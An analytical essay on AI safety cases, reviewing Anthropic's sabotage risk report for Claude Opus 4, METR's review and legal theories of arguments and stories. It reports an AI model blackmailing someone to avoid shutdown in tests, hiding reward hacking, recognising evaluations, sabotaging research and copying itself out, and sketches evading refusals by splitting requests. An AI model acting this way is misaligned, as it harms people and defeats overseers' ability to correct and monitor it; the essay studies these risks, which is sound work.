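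This part of the report is an argument in prose. Anthropic gives three reasons for the concealment claim. Earlier models left clear traces when they misbehaved in complicated ways, Opus 4 makes too many mistakes in general, and it did badly in three tests of sabotage skills. In one of these tests, SHADE-Arena, the model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and has to complete both without being caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before it acted, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic admits it isn't highly confident that it drew out the model's full ability in these tests.

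The evidence for the claim about goals comes mainly from an audit before release. Anthropic used well over a dozen kinds of test, and people spent hundreds of hours questioning the model. This work revealed no consistent hidden goals, but in rare, extreme test situations the model would do things such as blackmail someone it believed was about to shut it down. Anthropic therefore added a caveat that the model may still behave badly in isolated cases. To find out how much such an audit can detect, the company had twice asked auditors to examine models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors found the problem both times.

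Under each of the three claims, Anthropic then asks whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence, in effect raising the same undercutting defeater each time and answering it separately. For the reliability claim, it answers that it trained the model hard to be reliable, that a model which seems unreliable gets less work and fewer permissions, and that reliability has improved gradually from one model to the next. If Opus 4 were faking, models would have had to go quickly from real unreliability to skilled pretence. A reviewer can accept one of these points and reject another, as METR did when it accepted the point about the gradual trend but rejected the one about permissions.

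The dependencies between the claims are harder to see. Anthropic trusts its monitoring partly because of the concealment claim, since monitoring will probably catch a misbehaving model that cannot hide its reasoning. But Anthropic also cites the monitoring, which found few signs of a deceptive motive, as one reason to think that deception has not distorted the evidence for the concealment claim. The argument is partly circular, though it doesn't fail, because the tests and earlier models also support the concealment claim. Still, a reader who doubts that claim should give less weight to the clean monitoring record too. In a GSN diagram, the arrows would form a loop, which a simple program could have detected.

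### Nine pathways

Anthropic does not consider the general claims sufficient, so it also assesses nine risk pathways. For each one, it describes how the harm could occur, then rates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest action would be. It also lists the factors that make the pathway unlikely and labels each one weak, moderate or strong. The table shows the ratings for five of the nine pathways.

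| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Model's lack of bad intentions | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's confidential information | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside computer and operating there | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
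| Influencing the decisions of a major government | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

The ratings for frequency and complexity connect the pathways to the general claims. The claims about reliability and concealment make a pathway less plausible if it requires complex actions. The claim about goals makes a pathway less plausible if it requires frequent misbehaviour in many separate conversations, because the model would need a stable goal to do this.

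A leak needs neither, since the model could do serious damage with one simple action. Anthropic therefore considers leaks the least well controlled of the nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident. It is less worried about the consequences, because a leak would contribute to a catastrophe only indirectly, by weakening a company that Anthropic assumes reduces the risks from AI. Someone who rejects that assumption would assess this pathway quite differently.

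In a small evaluation of leaking, Anthropic let Opus 4 discover documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It ran 11 scenarios ten times each, and the model never leaked anything. Even if all 110 runs were independent, this result would rule out only leak rates above about 2.7% in such situations, at the usual 95% confidence (0.973¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real employees will seldom show a model such documents, so the leak rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But Anthropic points out that a handful of leaks could do damage, and it rates the model's lack of bad intentions as only a moderate protection against leaks.

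### Words instead of probabilities

Anthropic gives no probability of catastrophe, explaining that the pathways are not understood well enough for its staff to agree on a precise estimate. It also does not rank the pathways by expected harm. This is defensible, given how much the invented figures in the seven-part fragment by Barrett and colleagues depended on guesswork.

However, the labels leave a similar problem unsolved. In the detailed assessment, Anthropic lists one moderate and four weak factors against leaks, and three moderate factors against the insertion of hidden security flaws into its code. It gives no rule for combining them, so a reader cannot tell whether four weak factors count as much as two moderate ones. The conclusion that the overall risk is very low is an expert judgement, and the assessment does not show how the experts weighed the factors.

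All nine assessments also list the same factor, that the model seems to have no dangerous goals, so their support is less varied than it looks. If that claim is wrong, every pathway becomes more likely. A reviewer who checks the pathways one at a time could easily miss this, because in each assessment the claim is only one item on a list.

The nine pathways clearly fit the "list of assessed risk pathways" form, but they contain more reasoning than the two-line extracts in the earlier table show. For example, one pathway is that the model deliberately does poor research. Anthropic argues that people still take part in every critical piece of safety research, so poor work by the model would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. A critic can dispute that estimate. Anthropic also expects human involvement to offer less protection as it automates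 more of its research.

### Routes that are not on the list

A safety case built on a list of pathways has to address whether the list is complete, and Anthropic does this in two ways. It first describes its nine pathways as "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. At the end of the list, it adds that nobody deeply understands the range of possible risks, so it doesn't argue that the list is sufficient. It instead makes what it calls a narrower claim, that the same evidence can be used to argue that any severe sabotage pathway is already largely under control.

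It is doubtful whether this claim is narrower. It no longer requires the list to be complete, but it covers every pathway missing from the list. It would follow from the general claims if every severe pathway required either complex or frequent actions. The leak shows that a pathway may require neither, and Anthropic tolerates the leak mainly because the harm would be limited. The argument therefore needs the further premise that no unlisted pathway combines one simple action with severe harm. Anthropic comes close to recognising this gap when it concedes that its general evidence is less reassuring about one-off actions, but it doesn't argue for the premise.

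Writing the premise down would at least have let reviewers test it. An outside team could have spent a week looking for a single simple action with very serious consequences, and if it found none, that would have been some evidence for the premise.

### METR's verdict

METR reviewed the report by breaking it into 16 claims and rating each for the quality of its reasoning and the adequacy of the information. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two, which were the general claims about concealment and goals. It also agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. The review is more explicit in form than the report, since readers can quickly see which claims METR accepted.

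One of the 16 is the step from a low risk on each of the nine pathways to a low risk overall. METR rated both the reasoning and the information as sufficient and did not discuss it further. That seems generous, because even a listed pathway can leave out a route to harm. One of METR's own minor complaints is that the two pathways about safety research concentrate on how the model carries out experiments and neglect its influence on which research people decide to do.

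METR was more critical of the concealment claim. The claim is about "complex" tasks, and METR suggested defining "complex" by length of task, so that a reader could tell which tasks the claim rules out. The limit matters because some dangerous reasoning may be simple. METR does not think the claim covers simple thoughts about misaligned goals or about whether a test is under way. It thinks Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of such reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, so people who read the model's reasoning would not see it.

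This objection also affects the claim about goals, because Anthropic uses the concealment claim to defend its audit. Anthropic argues that a model that cannot hide complex plans could not have recognised and passed hundreds of staged tests while concealing its real aims. If recognising a test is simple, that defence is much weaker. METR still considered the risk low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had behaved much as expected after release.

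METR counted these two problems among the three "significant" issues in its final review. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it rated the complexity of the misbehaviour required, mainly for two pathways, sabotaging particular safety experiments and tampering with training data for future models. Much of the argument depends on these ratings, because the claims about reliability and concealment apply to pathways rated "high complexity". METR pointed out that current systems might be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

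Several of the minor issues concern single pieces of evidence. Anthropic treats the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it is unreliable at complex work, while METR thinks the two are almost unrelated. METR also disputes how Anthropic checked whether the model was hiding reward hacking (getting a good score in training without doing the task properly). Anthropic compared the model's reasoning with its code, and signs of cheating had become rarer in both at the same rate. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had really stopped cheating, because a model that was learning to hide its cheating would have mentioned it less while continuing to do it. METR replied that it isn't obvious what pattern to expect from such a model. In Toulmin's terms, this is a dispute about the warrant, since both sides accept the data.

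METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. The report does not indicate the relative importance of the three reasons for the concealment claim. If someone found a fault in SHADE-Arena, a reader could not tell whether Anthropic would still make the claim.

The number of open issues fell during the review. An earlier version of METR's text had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one has 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic and METR must have settled or dropped more than the net drop of 11. But two of the three remaining significant issues concern whether the model hides its real aims, which is the main thing the report was supposed to assess.

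Bowman and colleagues report that the internal reviewers likewise accepted the level of risk and had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agree with both reviews but don't endorse every concern, and they think they could have resolved some disagreements with more time.

### When the report stops applying

Anthropic was more precise about the future. It drew up a table of claims on which its conclusion depends, each with an example of what would cast doubt on it. Several entries have numbers:

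- A new method lets a model achieve less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on one of the sabotage tests.
- A new model reasons significantly better, by an amount comparable to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025.
- Fewer than 25 technical employees can see what a model is doing in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applies.

These are expiry conditions, and they had an effect immediately. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it judged that the report covered neither. Both had shown signs of recognising evaluations, which Anthropic describes as a warning that models may soon be able to undermine many of its assessments. The report did cover Opus 4.1, and METR agreed. A developer would have to test the three general claims again before applying them to a 2026 frontier model.

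The table only partly meets METR's request because it shows which claims are essential, but not which of the tests and observations supporting them are essential.

### The assurance checklist

Some assumptions are impossible for an outsider to test, however clearly the developer writes its argument. METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. It asked the company to confirm each assumption or not, with a short explanation. Among the assumptions were:

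- The company had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on the relevant capabilities.
- The model had no surprising features that METR did not know about and that would make it substantially more capable in the relevant ways.
- The training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.
- The company was not withholding anything that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities.

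METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. METR wanted to interview staff who had not yet seen the answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

Anthropic said in one answer that it had put only negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic attributes the mistake to internal miscommunication. It revised parts of the report and says that METR's questions helped speed up changes in how it trains models.

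The pressure matters because such training could teach a model to leave harmful intentions out of its written reasoning, which both the monitoring and the sabotage tests relied on. Anthropic's staff had not noticed that a background assumption about their own model was probably false. The checklist alone did not reveal this because the company's first answer was reassuring. METR found the problem by looking beyond that answer.

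The public cannot check much of this. METR published the questions but was not allowed to publish the answers. It worked under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic read the review before publication, though METR says the company changed nothing. Anthropic also redacted some technical details in the public version of its report, including an entire mitigating factor for one pathway. METR saw the full text and thought the redactions reasonable, but even METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

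### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, published about two months after the Hugging Face incident, define safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". This definition describes an explicit argument. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

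The guidelines are mainly a list of good practices. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check the training data, and that developers track whether a model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further progress. It also recommends tamper-proof records of the model's actions and a monitoring system that can alert someone on call and automatically pause a training run.

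Buhl and colleagues would not call a checklist of good practice a safety case, and the guidelines do not really fit anywhere on the scale of forms. They tell a developer what evidence to produce, but the developer still has to write the argument. One of the recommendations that The Indian Express describes shows how much work that would be. OpenAI wants automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, to be unable to see its step-by-step reasoning. As an argument, this might read:

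1. The graders never saw the model's reasoning.
2. A model that gets no reward for harmless-looking reasoning has no incentive to disguise it.
3. Therefore, if the model intends to misbehave, its reasoning will show this.

A reviewer could raise two doubts, both of which also came up with Opus 4. First, Anthropic's mistake shows that a developer can be wrong about what influenced the reasoning in training, so the first premise needs evidence. Second, the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a model might act on an intention without writing it down. The recommendation is still good, but a developer could follow it fully and have no answer to METR's main objection.

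The operational part of the guidelines has elements of other forms. thezvi's summary of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain how. These are short scenarios, and OpenAI connects them with dissent, so they could give employees a regular occasion to raise doubts. The list also includes "residual risk completeness", which sounds close to a completeness claim.

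thezvi remarks on this item that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern". He presumably means the habit of listing the known risks, dealing with each, and treating the result as safety. He thinks OpenAI's plan, if fully carried out, would be far better than current practice, but that it would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. Anthropic's nine pathways are open to the same worry, and at least Anthropic said openly that its list might not be sufficient.

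### Who approves the case

Developers have also made commitments about who must approve a safety decision. According to thezvi, OpenAI's guidelines name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a model isn't concentrated at one level of management. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions.

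Google DeepMind has a similar rule. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes the company's commitment to have bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The company's earlier plan for a "safety case with red team validation" indicates one kind of evidence, but neither commitment specifies the form of the case. The council could approve a GSN diagram, a list of pathways like Anthropic's, or a page stating that specialists are satisfied.

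OpenAI's November account is easier to place on the scale. It is an argument in prose, and a reader can question individual steps. For example, OpenAI justifies keeping training off the live internet by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. To turn the account into a safety case for a particular model, OpenAI would have to add a claim about how much risk is acceptable, and report how often its own models broke out of isolation in tests and what happened when they did.

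## What changes when a scenario is turned into an argument, or an argument into a scenario?

METR rewrote Anthropic's report as 16 claims, which allowed it to rate the report claim by claim. A reviewer can also rewrite a scenario as a set of claims, or turn an argument into a scenario. Either conversion can reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in the original, but some information is lost.

### From a story to premises

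Suppose that a critic of the cyber claim about novices submits this scenario:

> A company that runs four hospitals dismisses a bookkeeper with no technical training. She asks the chat service to help her take revenge, and the model refuses. Over the next two weeks she asks for the same help in small, harmless-looking pieces, and the model answers. Whenever she gets stuck, it explains her mistake. She breaks into the company's network without anyone noticing, and the hospitals have to work without patient records for a month.

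For the model to have helped a novice cause serious harm in this way, six premises have to be true.

| Premise | How to test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Access: someone like the bookkeeper can use the model. | Check who can open an account. |
| 2. Safeguards: the model's refusals and the filter fail against a person who keeps trying. | Give a red team two weeks to get past them. |
| 3. Help: the model supplies something she lacked and could not have got from a search engine. | Compare novices who have the model with novices who have web search. |
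| 4. Action: she goes through with the attack. | Look at records of attacks by former employees. |
| 5. Defences: the company fails to stop her. | Ask security specialists to test similar networks. |
| 6. Harm: a month without records does serious damage. | Study earlier failures of hospital computer systems. |

Readers tend to believe or disbelieve the story as a whole. With the list, they can test each premise separately and see which is weakest. Premise 3 is probably the weakest here. In the story, the model explains the bookkeeper's mistakes, but readers don't learn whether she could have found the same explanations online. The developer's cyber claim contradicts premise 3, so the developer can accept the other five and still reject the critic's conclusion. A developer who pointed to the filter instead would be disputing premise 2.

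The list leaves out the order and timing of events. In the story, two weeks pass between the refusal and the break-in, which gives the developer's security team time to notice the refused request and suspend the account. The six premises would not prompt a reviewer to ask what the security team was doing during those weeks.

*A Hybrid Formal Theory of Arguments, Stories and Criminal Evidence* describes a similar loss in criminal cases. In one of its examples, a Dutch case, a young man was suspected of shooting his former girlfriend's father during a quarrel. In a diagram of the argument against him, "he had a gun" and "he fired from close range" appear side by side as support for the conclusion. The diagram does not show that he needed the gun to fire it. It also omits the quarrel, which has no direct bearing on who fired but helps people understand what happened.

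The list also leaves out the bookkeeper's dismissal, which explains why she kept trying for two weeks and would help a reviewer estimate how many other people might do the same. The risk models of Goemans and colleagues don't include a motive either.

Some premises also tend to be true together. Suppose that one novice in ten is very determined. A determined novice has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards and then a 50% chance of going through with the attack. For everyone else, both chances are 5%. If researchers tested the two premises on separate groups of novices, they would get 9.5% for each (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), and multiplying these gives 0.9%. The correct figure is 2.7% (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0025), three times as high, because determined novices are more likely to do both. The critic can avoid this error by making each estimate conditional on the earlier premises, as Carlsmith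 did.

The bookkeeper's ability to adapt is harder to put into a list of premises. If the developer makes the filter stricter, a reviewer will lower the estimate for premise 2 and probably leave the others alone. But the bookkeeper may switch to another company's product that uses the same model with a weaker filter. To notice this, the reviewer has to go back to the scenario and ask what the bookkeeper would do next.

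### From an argument to a counter-scenario

To turn an argument into a scenario, a reviewer can suppose that all of the developer's evidence is true but the top claim is false, then write the most credible story of how that could happen. This story can be called a counter-scenario.

Suppose the developer has this evidence for the cyber claim (the figures are invented):

- In a trial, 100 novices with the model and 100 with web search solved an average of four exercises out of 20.
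- Security specialists read the transcripts and found only the kind of advice that textbooks contain.
- The model working alone scored below the pass mark.

The developer concludes that the model gives novices no significant help. Here is a counter-scenario:

> Ninety of the volunteers with the model trust it too much, follow its wrong suggestions and solve three exercises each. The other ten notice when it is wrong, ask better questions and solve 13 each, far more than they could have solved with a search engine. The specialists see nothing alarming in those ten conversations, because each answer is ordinary. The developer compares the averages, finds no difference and releases the model. Later, a few careful novices use it to carry out attacks they could not have carried out without it.

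The volunteers with the model still average four (90 × 3 + 10 × 13 = 400), so the story fits all the evidence, but the claim is false for one novice in ten. The story exposes the developer's unstated premise that a model which doesn't help novices on average doesn't help any sizeable group of them either.

The developer can check this premise with data it already has. If the counter-scenario is true, individual scores should vary much more among the volunteers with the model than among those with web search. If the spread is about the same, the counter-scenario becomes much less credible, and the developer can add the premise to the argument with the individual scores as evidence.

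Bex and Verheij (2011) describe a similar method in *Solving a Murder Case by Asking Critical Questions*. In the murder case, a scent test indicated that the suspect had been in the victim's car. Someone who suspects that the police tampered with the evidence can express this as an attack on the inference from the test to the suspect's presence, or as a rival story in which the tampering explains the test result. Bex and Verheij compare arguments and stories to "communicating vessels", because a change in one version of an analysis requires a matching change in the other.

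Unlike a story about the attack alone, a counter-scenario includes the testing, but it still leaves out the warrants. The developer may have good studies showing that these exercises predict success in real attacks, but the story shows only that the exercises came before the attacks.

Turning an argument into a scenario also hides the strength of the evidence. A scenario about a trial with 20 volunteers reads much like one about a trial with 200, although the smaller trial could easily miss a real difference between the groups.

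A reviewer can also nearly always find some counter-scenario, because the evidence in a safety case rarely proves its claim. The existence of a counter-scenario is therefore a weak objection by itself, and the reviewer has to consider how much its writer had to invent. A story in which the specialists all took bribes to stay silent requires a conspiracy, while the story about the ten careful volunteers requires only large differences in how well people use a tool. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so the reviewer should return to the argument before estimating any probabilities.

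### Anchored narratives

Lawyers and psychologists who study criminal evidence have tried to combine the two forms. In the early 1990s, Crombag, van Koppen and Wagenaar proposed the theory of anchored narratives. Verheij and Bex summarise and reconstruct it in *Accepting the Truth of a Story about the Facts*. In this theory, a court judging the facts decides whether each side's story is a good one, with a central action that the other elements explain and no loose ends. It also decides whether the evidence ties the story to reality.

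The tie, or anchor, is a common-sense rule that works much like Toulmin's warrant. If a policeman states that he saw Peter shoot at George, the statement proves nothing until the court accepts that policemen usually tell the truth. Such rules have exceptions, so the court may need to look more closely, for example if a witness may have a reason to lie. Liars don't normally tell the same lies, so a second witness who gives the same account can help, unless the two talked beforehand. The theory treats each closer look as a smaller story within the main one, with a more specific and therefore safer rule as its anchor.

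People often leave these rules unstated, and may reject them once somebody writes them down. Even legal systems disagree about them. English law allows a conviction on a confession alone, while Dutch law requires additional evidence, which suggests opposite views of how far to trust confessions. In the cyber example, a developer's story about a harmless novice may assume that people without training give up quickly. Once the developer states that rule, a reviewer will probably ask how quickly they give up, and whether the rule applies to novices with a grudge.

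Crombag, van Koppen and Wagenaar also drew up ten rules of evidence. One is that the anchors for different parts of a charge should be independent of each other. Applying this rule to Anthropic's report on Opus 4 would have highlighted that all nine pathway assessments relied on the same claim about the model's goals.

The theory has had critics since it appeared. According to Verheij and Bex, William Twining objected that it used the terms "story" and "argument" imprecisely and treated evidence as part of a story rather than as a means of argument. He also thought the ten rules were too simple to be universal. Den Boer complained that the theory did not separate how courts decide from how they should decide.

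The evidence for the theory is also limited. It comes from 35 "dubious" convictions. In each case, either an appeal court had weighed the evidence differently and reversed the conviction, or the defence lawyer still strongly believed it was wrong. Criminal lawyers supplied some of the cases, and one of the three researchers had been an expert witness in others. Cases chosen this way can illustrate how courts go wrong, but not how often, or whether well-anchored stories are more often true.

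### The hybrid theory

In Bex and colleagues' hybrid theory, a story explains the facts of a case, and arguments connect the story to the evidence. The theory relies on abductive inference, which means reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. It would be a fallacy to stop there, because other causes might have produced the same effect. Investigators therefore have to compare rival stories.

In the Dutch shooting, the prosecution said that the young man pulled out a gun and shot the father. The young man said that the mother had taken a gun out of her handbag, and that it went off by accident when he pushed her hand away. Both stories explain the death. The table lists the theory's tests for comparing such stories and applies them to the bookkeeper's story.

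| Test | What a reviewer asks about the bookkeeper's story |
|---|---|
| Support | Which events does evidence support? A red team may have got past the filter by splitting up its requests. |
| Contradiction | Which events does evidence count against? The trial found no benefit for novices on average. |
| Gaps | For which events is there no evidence either way? Perhaps nobody has tested the hospitals' defences. |
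| Consistency | Does the story contradict itself, for example about when she lost her access? |
| Plausibility | Does general knowledge support or count against the events and the links between them? |
| Completeness | Does the story include a motive, a goal, an action and its consequences? |

*The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case* (Bex, 2019) shows how the completeness test works. A man told the police that a stranger had attacked him and his wife in a wood and killed her. If this was a robbery, his account doesn't give the robber's motive, explain how the robber overpowered him, or mention a theft. If the attacker was a random killer, only the motive is missing, but such killers are rare. A reviewer could similarly compare a threat model with known cases of revenge by former employees.

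Bex and colleagues suggest ranking stories by their fit with the evidence, and considering plausibility only if they fit equally well. This is meant to stop a "good" story from displacing a true one. But counting pieces of evidence is crude, as Bex acknowledges, because one reliable DNA match is stronger evidence than several vague witness statements.

In a simplified version of the shooting, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the more plausible story wins. The prosecution's story is judged more plausible because "people like" the suspect supposedly threaten violence at the slightest provocation, while most women do not carry guns. The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but it also shows how a prejudice can settle a case. Because the prejudice is written down, somebody can challenge it. An AI developer who assumes that "people like our users" are harmless should expect that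 assumption to be challenged too.

The theory also doesn't settle how good a story has to be before a court should believe it. Bex and colleagues regard this as a legal decision rather than a matter of inference. In *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, Di Bello (2019) criticises two other analyses of the same killing, one based on arguments and one on scenarios. He argues that they cannot explain what proof beyond reasonable doubt requires because neither has a clear account of plausibility. The hybrid theory seems open to the same objection, because it also relies on plausibility.

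One response would be to use probabilities. *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof* rejects this and presents the hybrid approach in terms of argument and counterargument. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* (Verheij, 2019) instead connects arguments, scenarios and probabilities in one formal model. The model ranks possible combinations of events and evidence, with or without numbers. A developer who has set a numerical limit on risk will eventually need the numbers.

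### From a past crime to future safety

A criminal court considers something that has already happened. The hybrid theory makes this a formal requirement, because a story must explain facts that the evidence has established, such as a death. A claim that a model will not cause harm next year has no such fact to explain.

The theory still fits part of a safety case, because test results are past events. A review team can compare possible explanations of a low score much as a court compares accounts of a shooting. Bex recommends asking what else investigators would expect to observe if a story were true. A developer can often check this by running a new test, which is an advantage over a court, since a court cannot repeat the crime.

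The comparison works less well for the step from the model's abilities to future harm. A court looks for the best explanation. A harmless future with a probability of 95% would easily be the best story, but the remaining 5% may still be far too dangerous. A safety claim also has to cover every harmful story, while a prosecutor has to establish only one.

Reviewers also have less experience to guide them. Dutch police officers told Bex and Verheij that they begin with a range of standard scenarios when they find the first evidence of a crime. Similar experience could help with the bookkeeper scenario, because former employees took revenge on companies long before chat services existed. Nobody has comparable experience of AI models that sabotage their developers' research, so reviewers may judge a story about such a model by its resemblance to fiction.

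### A procedure for a review team

A review team could combine the two conversions with the tests from legal theory in the following procedure, which is not an established method.

1. Write down the top claim, the acceptable level of risk and the evidence. Record the evidence as bare results, such as "both groups solved four exercises on average", without interpretation.
2. Ask several people who did not work on the safety case to write counter-scenarios separately. Every piece of evidence must remain true and the top claim must be false.
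3. Check each story for contradictions and for a missing motive, goal, action or consequence. Repair the story or set it aside with a reason.
4. Ask what else people would observe if the story were true, and look for it, starting with data the developer already has.
5. Turn each remaining story into premises, and judge each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Write down the common-sense rule that connects each piece of evidence to its premise.
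6. Find the premise that the developer can most easily make false, for example with a stricter filter. Return to the story and write down how the person or model would respond to that change. If the response leads to harm, treat it as a new story.
7. Add any missing premises to the safety case. The developer must support each one with evidence, or record it as a residual doubt and justify accepting it.
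8. Estimate the combined risk from the remaining stories and any unlisted routes, and compare it with the acceptable level.
9. Repeat the search with new people until a round produces no new premises. Record who took part and how long they looked.

The full procedure could take weeks, but a team with only a day could still do the first four steps. In the cyber example, those steps would be enough to make someone look at the volunteers' individual scores.

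## Should developers be required to present explicit arguments?

A review team can start work only if the developer has shown it a claim and the evidence behind it. Frontier AI developers still largely decide for themselves how much to show. People who want governments to require explicit arguments usually reason roughly as follows:

1. A company that wants to train or release a dangerous system should have to show that it is safe enough.
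2. Outsiders can check the company's reasoning only if the company writes it out.
3. When an argument fails at a particular step, researchers learn what they need to work on.
4. Therefore, governments should require developers to present explicit arguments.

Much of the disagreement is about an unstated premise, that companies legally required to present arguments would write honest ones, and that these would be worth the resources needed to produce them. A critic can accept all three stated premises and still reject the conclusion by rejecting this one.

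### The burden of proof

Few people in this debate think critics should have to prove that an AI system is dangerous. If critics had to do this, a developer could protect itself by running fewer tests.

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that emphasizing safety cases would make them bear it. If a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, he puts the chance that it can make a high-assurance safety case below 20%. It would be difficult to rule out scheming, and the company would also have to protect the model from theft by the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

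He also expects companies to go ahead without such a case, since waiting for one could take years and rivals would overtake them. He thinks a company more responsible than its rivals should often go ahead, because it could use its own models to reduce the risk from theirs.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt sets out the main reply to his own view. Evidence about powerful AI will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it, so it matters politically whether the public hears that a company can't show its model is safe or that nobody has shown it is dangerous. A participant in a 2024 online discussion made the related point that developers could easily make a safety case for GPT-4, and if they can't make one for a far more powerful system, their failure shows that alignment research has not advanced enough.

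Greenblatt answers that developers would be more likely to write a bad safety case than to admit they couldn't write a good one. He doubts that complaints about a poorly argued document would lead to strong action. He is probably right about companies that write safety cases voluntarily. But this is a reason to give somebody the power to refuse permission, not a reason to lift the burden of proof from developers. Greenblatt thinks governments are unlikely to act that strongly in time, though that political forecast could turn out to be wrong.

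### Arguing for safety instead of looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, whose STPA method starts from possible losses, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She advised the American presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending safety cases as the solution. She later told a mailing list for safety engineers that this led her to study the subject and write a paper against adopting a safety case regime in the United States (Leveson 2014). In that paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" to mean only an argument for why a system is safe.

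Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias. In lecture slides titled *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she points out that people who set out to argue that something is safe can always find a way, whether or not it is. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety.

The slides also describe an alternative, the American military standard MIL-STD-882, which gives developers tasks such as identifying, tracking, and eliminating or controlling each hazard. To show what a search for danger can find, Leveson cites an STPA analysis of an American missile defence system. The analysts found so many ways the system might launch a missile by accident that its deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. The result is impressive, but Leveson is reporting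 on her own method, and a developer could use the same analysis as evidence in a safety case.

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and crashed, killing 14 people. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, and his Nimrod Review appeared in 2009. According to *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The aircraft was assumed to be safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, but poor design and modifications since the 1960s had created a risk that fuel would reach 400-degree pipes in the bottom of the fuselage.

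The Nimrod accident is good evidence of confirmation bias, but Leveson's slides overstate the inquiry's findings when they say it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists seven factors that combined over three decades, beginning with the design. His 2013 speech at the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference lists the outsourced safety case sixth, after organisational upheaval and funding cuts at the Ministry of Defence. He also wanted to improve safety cases, not abandon them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that he recommended writing them in-house and making them more focused and relevant.

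"Paper safety" means producing documents that confirm a system is safe without making it safer. Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* studies the wider problem of safety activities that reassure people without good reason. The harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. If nobody would have examined the Nimrod's fuel pipes even without the safety case, the ministry wasted £400,000. If the safety case persuaded someone not to examine them, it may have contributed to the deaths.

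### Is bad practice to blame?

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime, defends it in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging what companies write. He also disputes Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gives no source for it, and he says the North Sea data do not support it. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they can't show whether safety cases reduced accidents. Wilkinson accepts that major accidents are too rare to settle the question.

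He relies instead on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies were thinking about their operations in such a structured way for the first time. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review is useful evidence of what people in the industry believed, but it covered perceived benefits, not accident rates.

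Feakins and colleagues argue that paper safety results from doing safety cases badly, using them only to confirm a decision already made. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins similarly reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. However, they consider confirmation bias a credible objection. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that people writing a safety case also try to understand why the system may be unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is less hopeful, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

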